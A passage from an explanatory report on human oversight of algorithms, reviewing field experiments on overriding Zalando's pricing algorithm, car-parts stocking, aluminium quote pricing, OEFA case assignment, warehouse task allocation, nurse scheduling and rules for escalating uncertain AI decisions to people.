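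A similar problem probably affects their finding about refusals. On average, 45.3% of a participant's parole refusals were correct without AI, compared with 62.8% with the charts. But half of the candidates reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all refusals combined must have been correct even without AI. The average is probably lower because each participant made only eight decisions, and some refused parole to very few people or to nobody.

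The charts could hardly have helped anyone find a wrong recommendation. No real model produced the recommendations, so the researchers generated the charts with random numbers and made half of them indicate high bias. They also made half of the recommendations right and half wrong. Any effect the charts had could only have been general, such as reminding people to treat groups equally.

This probably explains most of the conflict with the biography study. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl checked whether the extra overrides were correct and found no improvement, while Daish and colleagues used a measure that improves as people make more decisions. A chart showing the direction of bias may still work better than highlighted words, because it gives the reviewer information she needs to choose the right overrides. Testing this would require a real model with a known bias, the same number of decisions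 in every condition, and a measure that records which group each participant favoured.

Even an accurate chart would describe a pattern across many decisions, while the reviewer is judging one application. The people who can retrain or withdraw the model can act on the pattern most directly. They can test for bias before launch by changing only an applicant's name or gender, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. They also need to monitor final decisions after people have overridden the AI, as the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends. Testing the fair AI alone would have missed the preference for German applicants that remained when professionals used it.

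## Overriding an algorithm's prices and stock choices

The Tapestry allocation experiment could not show whether a given override did harm, because it did not reveal what would have happened without the override. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested this for its own prices. It let managers propose prices as usual, then ignored a random share of their proposals. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report two such experiments in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*.

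### How Zalando sets a discount

Each week, Zalando forecasts how many units of each product it would sell in each country at each of 15 discounts. An algorithm then chooses the discount, between 0% and 70%, that should bring the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Safety limits cap the discount and how much a price can change in a week. The algorithm's price takes effect unless someone changes it.

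Category managers, who are each responsible for one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can change the algorithm's prices. Usually once a week, they pick out products they think need a deeper discount. They may have noticed that a trend is fading, or they may want to clear excess stock. *Price optimization at Zalando* (Gouttes, 2024) gives other examples of facts missing from the company's data, such as a competitor's aggressive campaign or a European football championship. Some overrides come from distrust of the algorithm, which category managers attributed in interviews to not being able to see how it worked.

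Firms also keep a right to override because pricing algorithms can fail badly. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook priced at $23 million and thousands of products priced by mistake at £0.01. Zalando's category managers could correct only the first kind of error, because they can lower a price but not raise it.

A pricing manager in each country approves or rejects the proposals in batches, which can contain thousands of products. The manager checks only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country's targets. Nobody reviews individual overrides before they take effect.

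Category managers propose the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm can set a different one for each. An average category contains about 39,000 products, so setting discounts country by country would multiply an already large job. But a jacket that needs 40% off to sell in Spain might sell well at 10% off in Norway, so a uniform 40% discount would give up revenue there.

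During the period studied, overrides covered about 7% of daily prices. They accounted for about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit. Managers may have overridden prices on products that were already selling badly, so these figures don't show that the overrides did harm.

### Two experiments in ignoring overrides

To limit the risk to the business, Huelden and colleagues included only overrides that looked bad in advance in their first experiment. They used the company's forecasts to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, ranked all overrides by the difference, and kept the worse half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando applied the managers' discounts to some of these products and used the algorithm's prices for the others. The category managers did not know about the experiment.

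The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, including those that looked promising. Managers had proposed and approved overrides for about 7% of the product–country pairs.

The researchers randomised groups of similar products rather than single items. If a black boot becomes cheaper, some customers will buy it instead of another black boot, so comparing the two would exaggerate the effect of the discount. They did not randomise customers, because shoppers would then have paid different prices for the same item.

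The table shows what changed when Zalando blocked overrides. The 95% intervals in brackets follow from the standard errors that the researchers report.

| | Experiment 1: overrides predicted to do badly | Experiment 2: all overridden products | Experiment 2: whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −65% (−69 to −62) | −39% (−46 to −33) | −5.5% (−10.6 to −0.4) |
| Revenue | −60% (−64 to −57) | −38% (−46 to −30) | −3.7% (−8.4 to +1.0) |
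| Profit | +237% (+178 to +295) | −13% (−29 to +4) | −3.6% (−9.1 to +1.9) |

Prices of the affected products rose by about 36% in the first experiment and 15% in the second. The paper's figures, 30% and 14%, are lower because they are differences in logarithms, reported as percentages without converting them. Blocking also made prices vary more between countries, as one would expect if managers' uniform discounts had been making them more similar.

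The 237% is so large because it is a percentage of a small number. With the overrides in place, one half of these products made a profit and the other half made a loss, so the total was close to zero. The researchers divide the change in profit by the size of the original profit, ignoring its sign, so a change from −€100 to €137 would count as 237%, as would one from €100 to €337. The direction of the effect is clear, but the percentage gives little indication of how much money Zalando gained.

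Fifteen days is also a short time to judge a discount. Sales fell by almost two thirds, so a lot of clothing stayed in the warehouse. If Zalando later had to sell it at 70% off, some of the gain would have disappeared. Category managers intervene partly to clear excess stock, and most of that benefit would appear after the experiment ended.

The paper's summary says that blocking all overrides "reduces revenues". In the second experiment, this was true of the overridden products, but the 3.7% fall in revenue across the whole range was not statistically significant. The algorithm seems to have compensated for the blocked discounts by slightly lowering other prices, so results for the overridden products alone overstate the policy's effect on the company.

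Profit on the overridden products did not change significantly either. A simpler comparison, limited to the 13 days of the experiment, shows a barely significant loss of 30%. But the products whose overrides Zalando blocked had already earned 22% less in the weeks before. The main analysis subtracts that earlier difference, which could be due to chance.

### Good and bad overrides

Huelden and colleagues wanted to see whether some overrides helped while others did harm, so they divided the overridden products in the second experiment into the top and bottom halves of the same ranking.

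| Effect of blocking | Lower-ranked half | Higher-ranked half |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −21% (−28 to −14) | −51% (−62 to −41) |
| Profit | +10.5% (−9 to +30) | −32% (−54 to −11) |

Blocking the higher-ranked overrides clearly cost money, so these managers had improved on the algorithm. Blocking the lower-ranked ones may have helped, but the interval includes zero.

The researchers attribute that uncertain result to the smaller number of products, which can't be the whole explanation. The lower-ranked half corresponds to the overrides in the first experiment, where blocking them raised profit by at least 178%, while here the interval's upper end is 30%. A near-zero starting point inflated the first figure, but the overrides also seem to have been different, since those in the first experiment cut prices by much more. The harm from low-ranked overrides probably depends on the season and the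 size of the discounts.

The first experiment provides further evidence that the ranking works. Blocking the lowest quarter of all overrides raised profit per product more than twice as much as blocking the next quarter did. The size of the price cut would not have worked as a warning sign in the second experiment, because blocking raised prices by about 15% in both halves.

### Turning the ranking into a filter

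Huelden and colleagues suggest using the ranking to filter overrides as managers propose them. Suppose a jacket costs Zalando €50. The algorithm has set its price at €80, and a category manager proposes €60. The filter would work in four steps:

1. Forecast sales at both prices. Say the forecast is 10 jackets a week at €80 and 20 at €60.
2. Calculate the profit at each price. Ten jackets at a margin of €30 bring in €300, and 20 jackets at a margin of €10 bring in €200.
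3. Subtract the algorithm's figure from the manager's. The override scores −€100.
4. Rank it against the other overrides. If it falls in the lowest group, block it or send it to someone for review, and otherwise let it through.

The filter would cost little to build because the company already produces the forecasts. It could also accept an override in one country and reject it in another, which would avoid some of the damage from uniform discounts.

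The benefit to Zalando may be modest. Overridden products earn about 7% of its profit. If each half earns about half of that, blocking the lower-ranked half would add around 0.4% to company profit (interval −0.3% to 1%), while blocking the higher-ranked half by mistake would cost about 1.1%. On these estimates, keeping the good overrides matters more than stopping the bad ones, so a filter that blocks only the very lowest scores would be better.

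The experiments tested blocking but not review, and the people in them did not know about the blocking. Managers who learn that a filter rejects some of their discounts might propose fewer careless ones, or might stop looking for products that need attention.

### Using the forecast to judge objections to the forecast

The filter's main weakness is that it relies on the forecast that the manager may be disputing. Suppose she proposed €60 because the jacket has gone out of fashion. Zalando would now sell only 2 jackets at €80, for a profit of €60, but 12 at €60, for a profit of €120. She is right, but the forecast doesn't include the change in fashion, so the filter still scores her override at −€100 and blocks it.

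The forecast is also least reliable for the unusual prices that managers tend to propose. According to Gouttes, Zalando never discounts its best-sellers heavily and gives its slowest sellers very high discounts. The model's training data therefore contain deep discounts mostly on unpopular products. When a manager proposes 50% off a popular dress, the forecast has to be extrapolated from products quite unlike it.

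A third problem is that an algorithm that picks the price with the highest predicted profit tends to pick prices whose profit is overestimated, even if the forecasts are accurate on average. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) compared two forecasting models of similar accuracy in a simulation. With the first model, the algorithm's prices were predicted to earn 15% more profit than prices chosen with perfect knowledge of demand, but they earned 7% less. With the second, they were predicted to earn 6% less and earned 8% less. A filter that used the first model would compare the manager's price with an overestimate of the profit from the algorithm's price.

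The ranking can still be informative, since the higher-ranked overrides at Zalando earned money. Huelden and colleagues think these overrides often took a price past one of the algorithm's safety limits. The limits exist because a forecast may be wrong, and exceeding one is less risky when a manager who knows fashion independently wants the same deeper discount that the forecast supports.

If this is right, the filter is good at detecting cases where the manager and the forecast agree but a safety limit blocks the decision, and much worse at detecting when the manager has private information that contradicts the forecast. Yet correcting the algorithm in the second kind of case is a large part of what a company wants from an expert.

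Sending low-scoring overrides for review would therefore be safer than blocking them, as long as the reviewer asks what the manager knows and doesn't just look at the score. A company could also let a small random share of low-scoring overrides through and compare their profits with those of the blocked ones. This would show whether the filter still works and give the forecasting model examples of prices that are rare in its data. Charles River Associates' *human in the loop dynamic pricing*, a consultancy's summary of research, notes that overrides change the sales data an algorithm learns from. This is partly why early overrides are useful, and a strict filter would lose that benefit.

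### Merchants who kept car parts on the shelf

A company can also sort overrides by a product feature unrelated to the forecast. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts that used software to identify parts that particular stores should stop carrying. Merchants could overrule the software and keep those parts. For each of 4,397 parts, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

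The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profit on parts whose sales were still growing, but reduced it on parts with mature or declining sales.

This fits the idea that people add most when there is little data. A part for a recent car model may sell slowly because few of those cars are old enough to break down. A merchant can foresee that demand will rise as the cars age, but the sales records contain little sign of this. For a part that has sold for fifteen years, the records probably contain most of the relevant information.

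A rule based on this result would let merchants overrule the software on new parts but require a reason for overruling it on older ones. It avoids the circularity of Zalando's filter, because a wrong forecast for a new part would not count against the merchant who objects to it. It is also cruder, because it treats all overrides on older parts alike, although some will be right, such as keeping a part after a rival supplier has closed.

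Both retailers let people override the software in only one direction. Category managers could only cut prices, and merchants could only keep parts that the software had marked for removal. Designers can't learn from either result what would happen if people could override the software in both directions.

### Giving salespeople a model of themselves

The trouble at Zalando was partly that people applied one discount too widely. Salespeople who price each order separately may instead charge different prices for similar orders without a good reason. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, studied this at an American company that sells aluminium to industrial clients. The company has thousands of products, many cut to order, and no price list.

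The researchers built a separate model for each of the 17 salespeople, using a regression to estimate how that person's past profit margins depended on order size, metal cost, the client's buying history and similar facts. They left out whether the client had accepted the price, so the model imitates what the salesperson usually charges in such a case rather than looking for the best price. It can still do better than the salesperson because it applies the same policy consistently and isn't affected by a bad morning or a memorable phone call.

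In the field experiment, a salesperson first entered her own price. For a random 60% of quotes, she then received an email showing both her price and her model's, and could accept the model's price, change her own or leave it as it was. For the other quotes, the email showed only her own price, so the extra chance to reconsider could not explain any difference between the two groups of quotes. The experiment lasted eight business days and covered 2,075 quotes.

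Profit was 11% higher, or about $11 per product line, on the quotes with a recommendation. Salespeople moved towards the model's price in only 19.5% of cases. If the recommendation made no difference to the other quotes, profit on the quotes they did move must have risen by about 56%.

The 11% figure is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own simulation, in which using the model's price for every quote raised expected profit by only 4.9%. Both figures could be right if salespeople followed the model mainly where their own price was far off. But a few large orders can strongly affect results over just eight days, so 11% may be more than a company should expect in the long run.

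### Splitting quotes between the model and the salesperson

In the same simulation, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer asked whether the model should price some quotes and the salesperson others. They first estimated how likely a client was to accept a given price. Expected profit is this probability multiplied by the profit if the client accepts. For example, if a salesperson's price would earn $100 and has a 60% chance of acceptance, its expected profit is $60. If the model's price would earn $120 and has a 55% chance, its expected profit is $66.

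They then trained a second model to predict this difference from the features of the quote and the client, and used its predictions to assign each quote to either the salesperson or the pricing model, whichever was likely to earn more. Expected profit was 7.8% higher than with the salespeople alone, compared with 4.9% higher when the pricing model handled every quote.

The second model sent salespeople the more complex quotes, such as those with many items or metal that needed processing. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, the dissertation behind the study, adds that human judgment was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. Past sales offer little guidance in these cases, as with new car parts.

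The split saves labour, because nobody has to price a routine quote only to have a filter reject it. But it loses a signal that Zalando's filter can use, which is that a manager wants to change the price and so may know something. The split also happens before anyone has spoken to the client, so it can't account for a routine order that is urgent and for which the client would pay more.

The evidence for the split is weaker than the evidence for the recommendations, because no client received a price under it. Both the division of quotes and the predicted 7.8% gain depend on the estimated chances of acceptance, and will be wrong if those estimates are wrong. The prediction is about profit, whereas the rules in a later section hand a case to a person when the AI is unsure of its answer.

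### How much control people need

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer would have preferred to make the model's price the default and let salespeople step in for unusual orders, but the company considered this too risky. The choice of default may matter a great deal. Zalando's managers changed about 7% of the algorithm's prices, while the salespeople did not use the model's advice about four times in five. The companies differ in many other ways, so this contrast is only suggestive. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports that both arrangements are common and cites hotels as a business where algorithms only advise the people who set prices.

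People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

This suggests that designers could easily win acceptance by letting people adjust each recommendation by a small amount. A narrow limit also restricts the damage from bad adjustments, but it may permit unhelpful adjustments while blocking useful ones. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer cite Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2005), who found that large adjustments to a statistical forecast improved it and small ones did not. A limit of five units would let a planner raise a forecast of 100 raincoats to 103 on a hunch, but not to 180 because a school had placed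 an order.

Letting people make limited adjustments makes most sense where they are free to ignore the algorithm, as the aluminium salespeople were. At Zalando the algorithm sets the price whether or not a manager likes it, so letting managers adjust the price is justified only if their changes lead to better prices.

For its sales campaigns, Zalando has since given people a different kind of control. The new system, which Birr and colleagues describe, chooses for each product the discount that maximises

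long-term profit + *α* × revenue during the campaign

Long-term profit includes an estimate of what unsold stock will earn later. Managers choose *α*, which sets how much long-term profit they will give up for revenue now. Suppose one discount would bring €100 of long-term profit and €200 of revenue, and a deeper one €90 and €260. With *α* = 0.1, the totals (long-term profit plus *α* times revenue) are €120 and €116, so the system picks the smaller discount. With *α* = 0.2, they are €140 and €142, so it picks the deeper one.

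The value of *α* alone means little to most managers, so they see the predicted revenue, profit and average discount for several values and choose among those. They control the company's goals, for which they are responsible, without having to set thousands of discounts by hand.

In 23 experiments across 12 countries in 2023 and 2024, Birr and colleagues compared the new system with the old one, in which people manually changed the algorithm's discounts. Profit was 6.0% higher with the new system (95% interval 0.8% to 11.0%), and revenue did not change significantly. The gain can't be credited to the removal of manual changes, because the new system also forecasts demand by the day instead of the week and pursues a different objective. All the researchers worked at Zalando while it developed the system.

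Because *α* is set for a whole country, a category manager also can't use it to act on what they know about a particular jacket. Raising *α* to clear that jacket would deepen the discounts on other products too. Zalando still allows manual intervention for unforeseen events, and Birr and colleagues give the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

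## Assigning cases and shifts to staff

Zalando's experiments took away managers' right to override an algorithm's prices. Similarly, OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, had an algorithm assign cases to a randomly chosen part of its legal staff, without input from their team leaders. Assignment is harder to automate than pricing in one respect, because a good decision has to suit the worker as well as the case.

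*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes the experiment. OEFA's analysts prepare sanctions against companies accused of breaking environmental rules. Each case needs three documents: the charges, a report recommending a decision, and the decision itself. The agency normally has nine months after notifying the company of the charges to finish the case, or the case lapses. By 2023 it had a large backlog, and it hired dozens of temporary analysts for about half a year. Team leaders, called managers here, had always distributed cases as they saw fit, often unevenly.

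### How the algorithm filled each list

OEFA developed the algorithm with an outside consultant. It worked in four steps:

1. Within each economic sector, separate the cases with a legal deadline before the end of 2023 from the rest. Shuffle each group at random and deal the cases out as evenly as possible among the analysts.
2. For each analyst, select the cases that are worth most in total, within limits on her time and on the number of cases. Important or urgent cases are worth more.
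3. Give each selected case start and finish dates, allowing a standard number of days for each document.
4. Do all this for 100 different shuffles, and keep the one in which the most cases would be finished by 31 December.

The second step is known as a knapsack problem, because it resembles choosing what to pack in a bag of limited size. An analyst with 20 working days might have three cases to choose from. The first would take 12 days and is worth 9 points, the second would take 10 days and is worth 7, and the third would take 9 days and is worth 6. Choosing the first would leave 8 days, too few for either of the others. The algorithm therefore picks the second and third, which together take 19 days and are worth 13 points.

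The standard number of days depended on a case's sector and complexity, but not on who would work on it. A complex mining case counted as the same number of days whether the lawyer had ten years' experience or had just arrived. The algorithm could balance workloads, but it had no basis for giving a difficult case to one analyst instead of another. OEFA also couldn't have given it much information about many of the analysts, since it ran the algorithm in June 2023, before hiring 34 of them.

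### Fewer cases finished on time

The algorithm first drew up a case list for every analyst. OEFA then deleted the lists for a randomly chosen group of analysts and had managers distribute those cases within the group. In the final sample, 39 analysts received 572 cases from managers and 56 analysts received 833 cases from the algorithm.

By 31 December, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases managers assigned and 37.8% of those the algorithm assigned. After adjusting for differences between cases and between analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced on-time completion by 5.0 percentage points, or about 42 cases. They compare this with the average for both groups combined, 40.4%.

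The evidence for a loss is moderate. The 95% interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from a loss of 10.1 points to a gain of 0.1. Adjusting only for sector gives an estimated loss of 4.3 points and a much wider interval. When the researchers reshuffled the group labels among analysts 1,000 times, about 7% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the real one. The result is more credible because they had registered the opposite prediction, so they were not looking for a loss.

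Changes that OEFA made after the randomisation are a bigger concern. It cancelled 7 of the 46 lists in the managers' group but only 2 of the 58 in the algorithm's group. If the cancelled lists would have gone to slow analysts, the managers' results look better than they should. The remaining analysts were similar in age, education and caseload, but these characteristics are weak evidence of how fast someone drafts. Managers also had fewer analysts to think about than usual, so they may have assigned cases more carefully. The researchers acknowledge that this could exaggerate the value of managers' discretion.

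Neither the algorithm nor the dates had a detectable effect on fines or appeals. This is weak evidence that quality stayed the same, because OEFA can only fine a company once it has finished the case, and the two groups may have finished different kinds of cases. The estimates are also imprecise. Fines could have been about a quarter lower with the algorithm or more than half higher, and the appeal rate, which averaged 31%, could have moved by almost 6 percentage points either way. The researchers had planned to count corrections to analysts' work, a more direct measure of quality, but could not get the data.

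### Who received the complex cases

Ferreira and Cermeño León think the managers did better because they knew who could handle difficult work. In the managers' group, cases given to experienced analysts were 15.3 percentage points more likely to be complex than cases given to others. In the algorithm's group, the difference was only 3.0 points, which could easily be chance. The algorithm also did worse almost entirely on complex cases. It reduced on-time completion by about 0.8 points for simple cases and 9.5 points for complex ones. The gap between these effects is significant only at the 10% level, and in another version of the analysis it is smaller and not significant.

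Giving complex cases to experienced people raises total output only if experience matters more for complex cases than for simple ones. For example, these could be two analysts' chances of finishing a case on time:

| | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced analyst | 60% | 50% |
| New analyst | 55% | 20% |

The two analysts finish 1.05 cases on average if the experienced one takes the complex case and the new one takes the simple case, but 0.80 if they swap. If the new analyst's chances were instead 40% and 30%, the experienced analyst's chances would be 20 percentage points higher on either kind of case, and they would finish 0.90 cases on average under both arrangements.

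The researchers found no overall advantage for experienced analysts after adjusting for other characteristics, and they don't report whether experienced analysts had an advantage on complex cases. They have good evidence that managers matched cases to people and the algorithm did not, but weaker evidence that this caused the loss.

They attribute the managers' success to "soft information", such as who writes well or stays reliable under pressure. But the matching they document depends on case complexity and analysts' years of experience, both of which OEFA had on file. The AI in the laboratory hiring task could not have the fit score, whereas here some of the managers' apparent private information may be data that nobody gave the algorithm. OEFA could allow different processing times for experienced and new analysts and rerun the comparison. Any advantage that managers still had would be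 a better measure of what only they know.

The experiment compared managers working alone with an algorithm that replaced them, so it also didn't test assignments that the algorithm recommends and the manager can change. The researchers name this combination as a subject for future work. A manager who starts from the algorithm's lists could move the few cases that seem badly placed and leave the rest. Whether this would help depends on which cases she moves, since Zalando's managers made both profitable and unprofitable overrides.

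### Whether dates add output or reorder it

The algorithm's lists came with suggested completion dates, which analysts could ignore. OEFA showed these dates for a random 35% of the cases that managers assigned. In the algorithm's group, 34 analysts saw dates for all their cases and 22 saw them for a random half. Cases with a date were 4.4 percentage points more likely to be finished on time, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 9.1.

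In comparisons between cases on the same analyst's list, the dates raised completion by 5.3 points where managers had assigned the cases and by 0.5 points where the algorithm had. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that scheduling help works better alongside managers' discretion. That is possible, but chance could easily produce a difference this large between the two effects.

Even if the dates worked, analysts may not have finished more cases. An analyst with time for six of her fifteen cases might do the five with dates first, add one more, and still finish six. The dates would look effective only because the other cases had to wait, and putting dates on every case would not help her finish more.

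The best test compares analysts who saw dates on all their cases with those who saw them on half. Going from half to all raised completion by an estimated 1.4 points or so, with an interval from roughly −5 to 8. In the managers' group, analysts with more dated cases finished more work overall, but managers chose who received those cases and may have given more of them to faster analysts.

Innovations for Poverty Action (2026), a research organisation that took part in the trial, concludes in its brief that automated assignment reduced productivity while a light scheduling tool improved it. That is too confident about the dates. They are cheap and did no visible harm, so an agency could reasonably try them, but it should count all finished cases, not just those given dates.

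### Workers who found an algorithm fairer

Replacing a manager with an algorithm had the opposite effect in a warehouse run by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) studied 50 hourly-paid workers who collected goods from shelves, working from lists of about 20 items. Half received their lists from a person and half by scanning a barcode. The person secretly followed the same algorithm, according to Washington University's Olin Blog (2021).

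Over 15 days, the workers who scanned a barcode were 15.6% to 17.9% more efficient. They also rated the assignment process about one standard deviation fairer. The gains were largest among the workers most sensitive to fairness, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. That supports fairness as the explanation, although the researchers collected only 108 questionnaires, about two per worker. With 25 people in each group, a few unusually fast workers could have distorted the result, but a second experiment with different workers produced similar findings.

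Automating assignment can affect output through how well tasks fit the workers and through how workers feel about the process. Bai and colleagues isolated the effect of workers' feelings by changing who appeared to assign warehouse work while keeping the work itself the same. Fit mattered little there, because one picker can collect a given list of items about as well as another. The Peruvian experiment at OEFA changed which cases people received, so it measured the two effects together. The algorithm may have pleased analysts and still reduced output by giving complex cases to the wrong people.

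There is little sign that fairness made much difference at OEFA. The algorithm did no better in teams where caseloads were more unequal, and those teams finished more of their cases on time. Some managers may have given more work to people who could get through it. Analysts in both groups received their lists as spreadsheets, so they may not have known or cared who had drawn them up.

Legal analysts might also react differently from warehouse workers. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) describes an earlier study by Lee in which people considered algorithmic decisions as fair as human ones for mechanical tasks, but less fair for tasks that need judgment. In Strobel's own online experiment, workers chose to perform less well when an automated rule, instead of a manager, decided their bonus, though they rated both processes equally fair. That experiment tested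 bonuses rather than assignments, and the workers picked a performance level without doing any work. But *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) also describes the experiments on AI management as contradictory, so an employer can't count on the warehouse gains.

Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that Bai links the finding to labour-intensive jobs where workers prize equality. In such jobs, letting managers change an algorithm's assignments could bring back the suspicion of favouritism that the algorithm had removed, and would achieve little if the tasks are interchangeable. The case for allowing changes is stronger in work like OEFA's, where it matters who does what. Managers there could record a reason for each change, such as an analyst's experience with mining law, so that colleagues can see it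 was not a favour.

### Advice on a hospital shift plan

Planners made the final decisions in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, the eye-tracking study mentioned earlier. It had only 16 participants, all from one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans, and four were nurses. Participants saw an existing plan and accepted or declined suggested changes, such as giving a nurse the day off when the forecast showed too many staff.

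A rule-based program produced the suggestions. It gave the plan penalty points for having too many or too few staff and for breaking working-time rules, then looked for single changes that reduced the total. The explanations were very brief but faithful, because each named the penalty that the change reduced most, for example "reduction of overstaffing". Each participant judged six suggestions with explanations and six without, in random order.

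| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

Participants welcomed the explanations, but the only statistically significant change was in where they looked. A study this small could easily miss a moderate effect on acceptance or confidence, and three participants didn't notice the explanations. Average viewing time was about 162 seconds in both conditions, so participants seem to have spent more time looking at the advice and less looking at the plan.

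The researchers suspect that the explanations reassured people without giving them evidence to evaluate. A more favourable reading is that the explanations saved planners from working out the purpose of each change. The study can't settle this, because it measured how many suggestions people accepted, not whether the suggestions were good.

Planners who look less at the plan could still miss problems when the software leaves out something important about the staff. One participant pointed out that nursing assistants and certified nurses have different qualifications, and wanted to see this information before deciding. Others said that a person has to consider colleagues' wishes. A change correctly labelled "reduction of understaffing" can still leave a night shift without enough certified nurses. A planner who knows the ward could notice this from the names on the plan, but not from the explanation.

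The same participants also used forecasts of staff absences and of how much care patients would need. One version added a shaded band around the forecast line to show its uncertainty. A wider band meant a less certain forecast, but many participants picked the day when the band was highest, even after reading a note on how to interpret it. Their average confidence in their decisions was 3.9 out of 7 with the band and 5.0 without it.

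Lower confidence in an uncertain forecast might be appropriate, but it doesn't tell a planner what to do. One participant asked what to do, while another said that uncertain absences would be a reason to schedule spare staff. The researchers recommend putting such instructions directly in the display. When absences are hard to predict, for example, the software could suggest adding one nurse to the late shift instead of leaving the planner to interpret the band.

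## Passing uncertain cases from the AI to a person

Planners in the hospital study saw that a forecast was uncertain and had to decide what to do about it. A system can instead act on its own uncertainty by deciding the cases it is probably right about and escalating the rest to a person. Companies also escalate cases when a person and an AI disagree or when an AI agent needs permission to act. Later sections discuss both.

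### When a review is worth its cost

Escalating a case makes sense if leaving it to the AI is likely to cost more than having a person decide it:

AI's error probability × cost of an error > reviewer's error probability × cost of an error + cost of a review

Dividing by the cost of an error gives the AI error probability above which a case should go to a person:

threshold = reviewer's error probability + (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

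Suppose a wrong decision costs a lender €500, a review costs €20 in time, and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. The threshold for escalating an application is then a 14% chance that the AI is wrong, which is the reviewer's 10% error rate plus 4% for the cost of the review (€20 / €500). If the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong, leaving the decision to it costs €100 on average. Escalating costs €70 on average, €50 from reviewer errors and €20 for the review, so it saves €30.

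The 10% must be the reviewer's error rate on the cases she receives. A lender that measures it on ordinary applications will probably set the threshold too low, because the AI passes her the unusual ones, which are often hard for people too. If she gets 25% of them wrong, the threshold rises to 29%. Reviewing the same application then costs €145, €45 more than leaving it to the AI.

When errors are cheap, review may never be worth its cost. If a wrong decision costs €50, a €20 review costs 40% as much as an error, so the threshold is 50% even for the reviewer who errs 10% of the time. An AI that picks the likelier of two answers should never have an error probability above 50%.

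The formula also assumes that both kinds of error cost the same. Suppose approving a bad loan costs €2,000 and refusing a good one costs €100. An approval with a 5% chance of being wrong then has an expected loss of €100, while a refusal with a 20% chance has an expected loss of only €20. The lender should review the approval first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

### Whether the AI's probabilities are right

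The rule needs a calibrated probability of error, meaning one that matches how often the AI is wrong. If a calibrated AI gives each of 100 applications a 20% chance of error, it will be wrong on about 20 of them.

A lender can check this by grouping past cases by the AI's stated chance of error. The rule would have left every application with a stated 5% chance of error to the AI. If the AI was actually wrong on 20% of them, reviewing them would have saved €30 each. The lender can fix this by treating a stated 5% as 20% in future cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) point out in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that this correction requires only a sample of cases with both the AI's probabilities and the right answers, and that the designer can repeat it as the cases gradually change.

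Finding out the right answers may be the hardest part, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The percentages a language model outputs may also be poor estimates of probability, as Lane and colleagues warned about GPT-4's ratings at Solve.

The probabilities also have to separate the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong, which calibration alone doesn't ensure. An AI that is wrong on 20% of applications and estimates a 20% chance of error for every application is perfectly calibrated, but the rule would escalate all of them or none.

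### Learning when to defer

Even if an AI is calibrated, its calibration does not show whether a person would do better. Systems with learned deferral are trained on records of both people's and the AI's decisions, and predict from a case's features which of the two should decide it. The model that divided quotes between aluminium salespeople and a pricing algorithm worked in a similar way.

Here is how this could change the lender's decisions, using the same costs as before:

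| Applicant | AI's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Cost if the AI decides | Cost if the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried employee | 5% | 8% | €25 | €60 |
| Recent arrival from abroad | 20% | 10% | €100 | €70 |
| Founder of a new business | 25% | 25% | €125 | €145 |

A fixed 14% threshold escalates both the recent arrival and the founder. Learned deferral escalates only the recent arrival, because the reviewer is no better than the AI at judging new businesses. To learn this, the system needs records of how reviewers decided all three kinds of application, including those the AI would normally handle alone.

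*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on algorithms that offer advice only when it is likely to improve on a person's own judgment. One such algorithm is tailored to each person's strengths.

Agarwal and colleagues object that earlier methods of this kind treat people's behaviour as fixed. A reviewer who learns that the AI sends her only difficult applications may work harder on each one, or trust the AI's recommendations less. The error rates in the table could therefore change once the lender starts using it.

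### Who should choose the cases

A company could instead let its staff choose which cases to hand to the AI. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared the two arrangements on an image classification task where the AI was more accurate than people. In one, people could classify each image themselves or delegate it to the AI. In the other, the AI passed the images it was uncertain about to people.

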